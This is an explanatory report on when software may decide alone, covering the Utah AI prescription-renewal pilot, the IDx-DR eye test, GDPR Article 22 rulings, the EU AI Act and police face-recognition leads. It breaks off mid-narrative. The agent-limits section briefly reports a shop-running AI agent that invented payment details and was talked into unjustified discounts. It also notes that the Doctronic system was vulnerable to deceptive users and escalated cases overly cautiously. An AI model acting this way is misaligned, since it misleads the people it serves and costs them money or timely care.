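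Good results on past cases may not carry over to new ones. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, told state regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. In the Utah pilot, physicians agreed with only 91% of the renewals it recommended. The urgent-care result was a poor guide to the pilot, though the gap does not show that the system got worse, because urgent care and long-term medication are different work.

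Agreement between officials and software is better evidence during silent running than at the approval stage, where the software's proposal can influence the person reviewing it. The advice stage mainly tests how people use the software, so poor results there do not prove that the software would be unsafe deciding alone.

Before the office lets software decide alone, it should set the conditions for returning decisions to officials, and it should keep enough trained officials to take the work back. Suppose it audits 300 decisions a month and tolerates an error rate of 1%. If the software's error rate were exactly 1%, the audit would find seven or more errors in about one month in 30, so seven is a reasonable trigger for returning the work. But if the error rate doubled to 2%, the audit would reach seven in only about 40% of months. An audit of one decision in ten also finds, on average, only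 one in ten errors, which leaves most victims unidentified.

### How many clean cases are enough

Some errors are so harmful that the office will want evidence that they almost never happen. If each case carries a probability p of such an error, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

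After 250 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the office needs about 30,000 cases without an error. If one error turns up, it needs about 47,000 cases in total, and if two do, about 63,000.

These totals hold only if somebody would have noticed every error. If reviewers catch only half, 30,000 apparently clean cases support an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 on the error rate. The cases must also be independent. If they come in batches of ten that share a data feed and succeed or fail together, 30,000 of them provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent cases.

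The count also applies only to the conditions that produced it. If a tenth of the 30,000 claimants had irregular earnings, the bound for that group is 1 in 1,000, and an office that extended the software to self-employed people would have no evidence yet for them. A new model version can fail on cases that the old one got right. The office can run the new version on its stored files, which is much quicker than collecting 30,000 new cases, but this doesn't test it on new kinds of claim.

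Adversaries cause a different problem because they look for cases the software gets wrong. Thousands of honest patients could renew prescriptions without trouble before one person found a lie that worked and shared it. The old error rate would then no longer apply, even though the software had not changed. An office can pay testers to attack the system, but if they fail to break it, the 3/n bound does not apply, because their attempts are not a random sample of what attackers will try.

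### An eye test that refers patients without a doctor

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy from retinal images without a doctor interpreting them. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness. Abràmoff and colleagues described the trial behind the decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*.

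At ten primary care sites, the researchers enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff photographed each person's eyes, and the software gave a result. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and 819 people had usable results from both. The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. After adjusting for their deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%, above their targets of 85% and 82.5%. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target.

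The software missed one sick patient in eight, which would be alarming if it decided on treatment, but it only decides who needs a specialist. Patients who test positive are referred, and the rest are tested again in 12 months. The 65 people it wrongly flagged would have had an unnecessary eye examination. The 25 it wrongly cleared faced a more serious risk because their disease could progress before the next test.

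Many patients would otherwise have had no examination. The FDA said when it authorised the device that about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. If 240 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and half of the 1,000 see a specialist who never makes a mistake, about 120 learn that they are ill. If all 1,000 take the software's test instead, it flags about 210 of the 240. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, because some patients will skip the test and others will ignore the referral. Still, it shows why a trial of 819 people could justify giving the software this decision, although the trial was far too small to rule out rare errors.

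### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company while it tests an AI product. State and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements for Doctronic and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term, requires monthly reports and lets either side end the arrangement at any time.

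Doctronic's system may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of about 190 drugs. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each one soon afterwards, and in the third, clinicians check a random sample, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

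Accounts of these phases differ on how much evidence each would provide. Healthesystems describes a first phase of 250 patients and a second of 1,000 in which physicians review every decision afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase. Becker's reports a first phase of 250 prescriptions for each class of medication. That would be a much stricter test than 250 patients in all, because 250 patients would average little more than one per drug.

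In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. State officials refused, saying a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the first phase, but it gave the board no reason to accept the later phases. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

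Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one physician thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, based on the information the AI had gathered. Physicians also judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

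For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of these, and neither physician would support about 22. Those 22 would not necessarily be dangerous, since the physicians might approve them with more information. But the method behind the 97% figure favors the AI, because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with it. Second opinions on a sample of the approved renewals could have lowered the figure. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

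The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after it started. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to users who tried to deceive it. Even if 250 renewals passed without a serious incident, the true rate of such incidents could still be 12 per 1,000.

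Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations were overly cautious. That might help patients, but the existing results would not cover the retuned system. The extra renewals would come from cases it previously escalated, so its record on easier cases would be a poor guide to them.

Utah has set numerical tests for other companies. Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medication, needs more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla Health's software writes new prescriptions for acne creams. To advance, it needs 95% agreement and must not miss any "hard stop", a patient for whom the drug is unsuitable, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives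 With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's 91% would fail both companies' agreement tests, while its 97% would pass Nolla's but fail Legion's. An agreement threshold is therefore of little use until the regulator defines agreement.

Small samples also weaken these tests. Legion is allowed at most four disagreements in 250 requests, but software with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight. The rule on hard stops is less strict than it looks, because only patients who should trigger one count towards the sample size. HealthDay reports that Nolla's first phase covers 100 patients. If five of them should trigger a hard stop and the software stops all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

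Physicians also disagree with each other. In Doctronic's results, the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed renewals. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore asks companies to compare how often the AI disagrees with physicians with how often physicians disagree among themselves, and to publish the results that led to each change of phase. Applicants must also plan for a "phase rollback" if performance deteriorates, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. These requirements are sensible, but patients need to know whether the renewals harmed anyone, and agreement is only a proxy for that.

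### Public rules in Canada and the United States

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, whether a system may decide alone depends mainly on the stakes. A federal department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system at one of four levels, from slight, brief and reversible effects at Level I to very serious and permanent ones at Level IV. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

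Under such a rule, the hypothetical benefits office might let software issue a £50 penalty but not end a claim. The rule protects people from a system whose good test results are misleading. But it would also keep a person in charge of serious decisions even when software makes better ones. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and they can reduce the score by planning enough safeguards. A system just above the Level III boundary could therefore fall to Level II, where no person has to decide.

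The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example when compliance would unacceptably impede critical operations.

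M-25-21 does not generally require a person to make the final decision, so an American agency could automate a decision that a Canadian department would have to leave to an official. Neither the American nor the Canadian document sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test cases, so an American agency could test its software on 200 files or 30,000 and claim either way to have tested it. Utah's agreement tests are cruder than they appear, but a company can fail them.

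### Approval limits for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with many steps, such as finding a supplier, negotiating a price and paying the bill. Nobody can check every step, so an organisation has to decide which actions need approval. It can start from the spending limits that it already sets for staff. Approval is worth its cost when the expected loss from a mistake is larger. If approval costs k and catches every error, the agent errs with probability q, and the organisation recovers a share r of any wrong payment, it should require approval for payments above

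V = k / [q(1 − r)]

Suppose approving a payment takes £4 of a manager's time. After 300 payments without an error, q could be as high as 1%, so the limit is £400 if the organisation can recover none of the money paid wrongly. The limit rises to £4,000 if the organisation can recover 90% of that money, or if the agent reaches 3,000 payments without an error. But a clean record on small payments does not show how the agent would handle large ones, which attract more fraud, so the organisation should raise the limit gradually.

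A limit on each payment is also not enough, because an agent that may spend £50 at a time can lose £20,000 in 400 transactions. It needs a daily limit too. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which an agent ran a small shop for a month. The agent invented payment details, sold items below cost and let customers talk it into unjustified discounts, so the shop could lose money even if every sale was small.

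Many harmful actions involve no payment. Deleting a record or sending a confidential file may be impossible to undo, so such actions need approval whatever their value. Limits on scope restrict which records and tools the agent can use and which kinds of case it can handle. Utah's pilot relies mainly on these limits, with a fixed list of drugs and a ban on changing doses. The organisation and the person affected may also disagree about whether an action is reversible. An office can refund a wrongful deduction, but the refund will not restore a tenancy that the claimant lost because the deduction left her unable to pay her rent.

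Written limits may not describe how an agent works in practice. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them. An agent with narrow authority can be highly autonomous if nobody reviews its work. In a simulated supply chain, the paper's proposed autonomy score was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped companies near the start of the chain and harmed those nearer the customer, so a single autonomy limit for every agent could be a mistake.

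*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an established method, and changes the weight as evidence about the AI accumulates. The weight depends little on the AI's stated confidence and more on its record. In simulations this policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the established method did better when the AI was persistently poor. Averaging suits investments, where a fund can buy half as many shares. Arresting someone or ending a claim is all-or-nothing, so an office would have to adjust the AI's authority by changing which cases it decides.

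There is little evidence that any of these limits prevents harm. Dixon used simulations and replayed market history, and Trumpler and colleagues used a simulated game. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults, who often wanted an AI agent to do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final say. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health care. Their answers can help in designing a product that people will accept, but cannot show where a limit should be. An organisation could learn more by recording how many actions each limit sent for approval and how many of those were wrong, and by auditing a sample of the actions just below the limit.

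## Laws that reserve the final decision to a person

Some laws require a person to make certain decisions, however accurate the software proves in testing. Others allow software to decide but give the person affected a way to reach a human afterwards.

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first ruled on the scope of this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved.

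### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. In an EU country, the benefits office's overnight penalty notice would meet all three. The notice results from a simple comparison of two wage figures, but Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, not just AI.

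The wording suggests a right that people must exercise, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition. An organisation that breaks it acts unlawfully even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The benefits office has no contract with the claimant, and a claimant who needs the money has little freedom to refuse consent. The office would therefore need a law that authorises automated penalties. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which countries may pass such a law.

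An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. According to the CJEU, a national law that authorises automated decisions must guarantee the same three rights, and must also require sound statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion.

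### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by involving a person, provided that the person's involvement is real. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a barristers' chambers, calls the word "solely" a longstanding concern. If any human involvement were enough, an organisation could escape the prohibition by having someone approve the system's decisions without reviewing them.

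Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An official who may cancel penalties but sees only two wage figures would lack the relevant data.

A regulator cannot tell from a signature whether a reviewer met these conditions. It would need records such as how long she spent on each case, which documents she opened and what she did when they contradicted the software. Her override rate is a poor substitute. Even a reviewer who formally meets every condition may miss errors, as the research on bail judges and other reviewers shows.

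### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. It assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

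OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under Article 22 to explain the score. The lender might have such a duty, but it could not fulfil it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

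The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. The effect on applicants was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court found, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was low. Under a narrower reading, companies could have avoided Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another officially make the decision.

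The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies. The only possible exception in German law was a provision that regulated how lenders use credit scores but not how agencies produce them, so the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was adequate. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

The judgment also left open how much reliance on a score is too much. The Wiesbaden court assumed in its question that lenders drew strongly on the score, so the CJEU did not have to set a minimum. The judgment also describes the score as playing a "determining role", which could be a stricter test. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, asks what "draws strongly" means in practice and how anyone could recognise it.

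A bank can refuse nearly all applicants with low scores even if the score itself changes few decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of low scorers. When it hides the score from loan officers for a random sample of similar applicants, they still refuse 80%, because most of these applicants also have low incomes or unpaid debts. Seeing the score therefore changed the outcome for only 15 in every 100. A court would probably call the score decisive if it looked at the refusal rate, but might not if it looked at the score's effect.

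The test also makes a credit agency's legal duties depend on what its clients do. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, read the judgment as meaning that an agency makes automated decisions when lenders rely heavily on its scores. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another, and the agency may not know how heavily each bank relies on it. An agency could ask its clients how they use scores, but a client that wants to keep buying them has a reason to understate its reliance.

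The judgment concerns credit, but its reasoning could also apply to a fraud score that a supplier sells to a benefits office. If officials penalised nearly everyone with a high score, the supplier might be making automated decisions even though it never sent anyone a notice.

### The explanation owed

People can ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk.

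The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming trade secrecy. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The agency provided nothing more, yet the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had met its obligation. There was also evidence that the information the agency gave CK implied she was creditworthy, although the real assessment had led to a refusal.

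CK went back to court, where an expert recommended that the agency disclose the data it used, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule over the year around her assessment, so that she could check that the information was accurate.

The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, and that a complex formula or a description of every step does not satisfy it. The organisation must explain in plain language which of the person's data it used and how, and it cannot refuse because the calculation is complicated. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

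In the benefits office, such an explanation might read, "If the tax record had shown £600 for March, we would not have issued this penalty." The claimant would know that the second wage payment caused the problem and could send the payslip that explains it. A list of weights would be harder for her to use.

This kind of explanation can still leave out a lot, because several changes might each have reversed the result and an organisation can choose to report only the least embarrassing one. A lender could tell an applicant that an extra €200 of income would have secured the loan, without adding that a different postcode would have too. Regulators could require organisations to report every factor that could have reversed the result by itself.

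Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU found Austria's general rule against access in such cases incompatible with the GDPR. An outside check is valuable because the agency's account of its method had conflicted with the result. But the check came late for CK, as the CJEU ruled more than five years after she had won in Austria.

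The right to this explanation is linked to automated decisions under Article 22. So an office that adds meaningful human review may no longer have to give one under this provision, even if the software supplied most of the reasoning.

### Changing the rule in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also relax the test of whether automation is necessary for a contract.

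Member states were unwilling to change Article 22's structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that their first compromise text had dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency's April explanatory note on a second text, confirmed that the prohibition and its exceptions would stay. But the preamble would say that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

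That clarification matters because a person could make almost any lending decision given enough time, so a literal reading of "necessary" would leave the contract exception covering very little. But if it no longer matters whether a person could do the work, a bank can replace its loan officers and then claim that its contracts require automation. The customer could still ask for human intervention after a refusal, but the bank would need fewer people who know how to assess a loan.

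The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not list Article 22 among the main changes. That is consistent with the April compromise, but it is only weak evidence that the compromise's wording survived. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which it expects to reach in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until a new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 and the CJEU's reading of it apply.

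The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 of the GDPR with looser rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically without meeting one of Article 22's three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

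The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not specify how long a review should take or what a reviewer must see, though ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU issued it after the UK left the EU.

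The main practical effect is that a person reviews a decision after it is made instead of before, and only if the person affected asks. The table shows what this could mean for 1,000 penalty notices, 50 of them wrong. The assumptions are that an official who checks every notice in advance catches 80% of the wrong ones, and that review on request corrects 90% of the wrong ones that claimants contest.

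| Arrangement | Wrong notices corrected | Wrong notices left |
|---|---|---|
| Official checks every notice in advance | 40 | 10 |
| Review on request; 20% of wronged claimants ask | 9 | 41 |
| Review on request; 60% ask | 27 | 23 |
| Review on request; 90% ask | about 40 | about 10 |

Review on request can work as well as checking decisions in advance only if nearly everyone with a good case asks for it. Review on request costs much less, and a claimant who contests a notice can supply evidence that the official lacked. But people who are ill, frightened or unable to understand the notice are less likely to contest it, and those who do contest it may already have lost the money. An office that relies on review on request should therefore postpone deductions until the deadline for contesting them has passed, and measure how many people ask for review.

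### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and public benefits. It divides duties between the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support. Deployers that use one of the listed high-risk systems to make or assist with decisions about people must also tell those people.

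Neither article generally requires a person to make the final decision. A system that issued penalties automatically could comply if a trained official could monitor it, reverse its decisions and switch it off. Article 22 of the GDPR might still prohibit the penalties. The Act adds stricter rules for biometric identification.

Unlike Article 22, Article 14 applies even when a person makes every decision. If a supplier sells the benefits office a fraud model with only an "approve" button and no access to the wage dates, the Act gives the office grounds to demand a better product. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in many significant decisions that a deployer bases on its output. That could help a claimant whose case falls outside Article 22 because an official reviewed it.

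The Act applies only to AI, so it would probably not cover a program that compares two wage figures by a rule that officials wrote, however much harm the program's notices did. Requiring people to be aware of automation bias is also a weak protection, since the bias has persisted in some studies despite training.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. EU legislators agreed on a new timetable in May 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment moved the start date for listed uses, such as recruitment and benefits, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An EU job applicant rejected by software before December 2027 will have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

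### Letting software approve but not refuse

Article 22 does not distinguish between favorable and unfavorable decisions, so it can apply to an automatic loan approval as well as a refusal. Some American laws restrict only decisions that harm the person.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers software that health insurers use to decide whether to pay for treatment. The software may approve treatment by itself, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. That person must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. In September 2026 California also adopted a law against letting AI alone decide to fire a worker.

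A wrong refusal can do more harm than a wrong approval. If an insurer wrongly approves a scan, it loses the price of the scan, but if it wrongly refuses one, the patient may lose her health. Similarly, an employer who wrongly keeps a worker loses some wages, but a worker who is wrongly fired can lose his home. If refusal needs stronger evidence than approval, a law can sensibly let software approve but not refuse. This also gives patients quicker approvals and physicians more time for difficult requests.

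The rule also makes refusals more expensive. If a reviewing physician costs an insurer $150 an hour, a 12-minute review costs $30, so letting the software approve a $25 test is cheaper than having the physician refuse it. But if the physician signs 60 refusals in ten minutes, each costs about 42 cents, and refusing the test saves the insurer money again.

A reviewer who signs 60 refusals at ten seconds each would breach SB 1120, because nobody can consider a patient's history in that time. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, and a patient who receives one refusal cannot see the other 59, so a regulator would have to inspect the insurer's records to find them. The word "alone" is similarly hard to enforce in employment, where a manager who signs a list of dismissals each Friday could claim to have made every decision on it.

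Even a careful physician may find it hard to judge these requests independently. If the software immediately approves 80% of requests, she knows that the other 20% failed its test. She may treat that as evidence against the patient, although the software may only have lacked a document. An insurer could reduce this effect by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved and checking whether she refuses those too.

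The distinction between approval and refusal also fails when resources are limited or an award is partial. A hospital that automatically gives one patient the only free bed denies it to everyone else who needs it. A benefits office could approve a claim for £100 when the claimant was entitled to £150, and record only an approval. A law of this kind should therefore treat a partial award as a refusal of the rest and not exempt software that chooses between competing applicants.

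### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

One argument for a right to a human decision is about dignity. A credit score predicts how an applicant will behave from how others in her group have behaved. On this view, an institution that is about to do something serious to a person owes her the attention of somebody who can understand her reasons. Evidence that software makes fewer errors does not answer this argument, which is about how institutions should treat people. The argument does not support bulk signing, however, because a physician who spends ten seconds on a refusal does not give the patient that attention.

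Another argument is that people should be able to contest decisions. The CJEU reasoned that people cannot effectively express their views or challenge a decision if they do not understand why an organisation made it. A human decision-maker can listen to an objection and ask a question that nobody planned for. This argument supports access to a person with the power to change the result, but that person need not have made the original decision.

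The strongest practical argument for leaving the final decision to a person is that the record may omit individual circumstances. A claimant may have been in hospital when a form was due, or may have received two months' wages in one payment. If the record has no field for the explanation, better software cannot find it there, but a person can ask the claimant. The skilled bail judges who beat the algorithm also seem to have used facts that the score did not include.

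However, a right to a human decision can lead to worse decisions. Most of the judges who overrode the bail algorithm did worse than it would have done at the same release rate. People can also be tired, prejudiced or inconsistent, and an official who decides by rules of thumb may take no more account of individual circumstances than a program does. If software wrongly refuses 2% of 10,000 eligible applicants and officials wrongly refuse 5%, reserving the decision to officials causes 300 more wrongful refusals. Those applicants also have a claim to fair treatment, but they will never know that the software would have approved them.

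The average can also hide a group that needs a human decision, such as the claimants with irregular earnings, whom the software judged less accurately than officials did. A right to choose a human decision could therefore work better than leaving every case to officials or every case to software, provided that applicants can tell which group they are in. A good explanation would help them tell. The choice would achieve little if officials looked only at the data the software had already used. The claimant with two wage payments in March would benefit more from a right to have somebody read her payslips before the office takes her money than from a right to an official's signature on the notice.

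## When police may arrest or search on a machine-generated lead

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when police investigate crimes, which a separate EU data protection directive covers. The United States had no federal law on face recognition in August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025). American courts judge an arrest or search based on a face match mainly under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Judges developed its rules in cases about older sources that also make mistakes, such as informants and drug dogs.

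### Informants, dogs and sworn statements

In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of selling drugs. It predicted that the wife would drive their car to Florida and the husband would fly down a few days later to drive it back, loaded with drugs. Police confirmed that he flew to Florida, spent the night in a room registered to his wife and set off north by car the next morning. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the letter alone would not have justified a search, but that the letter and the surveillance together did. The Court told judges to weigh all the circumstances and decide whether there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime.

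The surveillance helped because someone who knew the couple's unusual travel plans was more likely to know about the drugs too. Face matches don't gain credibility this way. If police confirm that a candidate lives at the address on his driving licence, they verify the database entry but learn nothing about whether he is the person in the picture being matched.

*Florida v. Harris* (2013) is closer to face recognition because it concerns error rates. A drug-detection dog alerted to a truck, and the officer found methamphetamine ingredients, which the dog was not trained to detect. The dog later alerted to the same truck again, and the officer found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court required prosecutors to produce records of the dog's performance in the field, including false alerts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, reasoning that field records miss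 the drugs a dog fails to notice and that an apparent false alert may be a correct response to a lingering smell. If a dog has passed a genuine reliability test in controlled conditions, a court can presume that its alert gives probable cause, unless the defendant shows otherwise.

Prosecutors could cite *Harris* to argue that good laboratory results are enough for face recognition, even if nobody knows its error rate in the field. But a dog that alerts to a car with no drugs in it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. A wrong face match has no similar explanation, because the person named either is or is not the person in the picture. A dog also sniffs one car at a time, whereas the share of wrong face matches depends on the database and the threshold as well as the software. A laboratory test at a threshold of 0.90 therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of a search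 that police ran with no threshold, which always returns a name.

*Harris* also requires that defendants have a chance to challenge the dog's reliability, but it is hard for them to challenge a face search they know little about. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and a private firm filed for Robert Dillon, describes an earlier example. In 2015 detectives in Jacksonville, Florida, ran a face search for the seller in a $50 crack cocaine deal, and an analyst identified Willie Lynch as the likely culprit even though the software had rated the match as low confidence. Lynch could not get enough information before trial to contest the search. Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025) reports that a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that police must tell defendants when they have used face recognition.

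A judge who considers a warrant usually sees only what the officer swears to. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge the warrant if the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court sets the false statement aside and asks whether the rest still establishes probable cause. For misleading omissions, lower courts add the missing facts and ask the same question.

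A careless mistake is not enough to invalidate a warrant under *Franks*, so police forces have an incentive not to record how often their face matches are wrong. An officer who doesn't know the error rate cannot knowingly conceal it. Judges could remove this incentive by refusing to rely on a match unless the officer states how many candidates the search returned, how good the picture was and what, if anything, the force knows about its error rate.

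### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Dillon's complaint alleges that a poor match passed through several checks. These allegations are not court findings.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day an officer watched the security footage and photographed the screen with his phone. In the photographs, the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The complaint alleges that police used these photographs for the face search instead of a copy of the video.

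The restaurant's manager told the investigating officer that the man was a regular customer. The officer sent the photographs to nearby agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office submitted them to a face recognition program. On 15 December the sergeant reported that the photographs were "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. According to the complaint, Dillon was one name on a list of candidates, but the sergeant did not say how long the list was or how the others had scored. There is no sign that the investigating officer asked.

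The officer phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, and would cooperate with local police. According to the complaint, the officer left this call out of his file.

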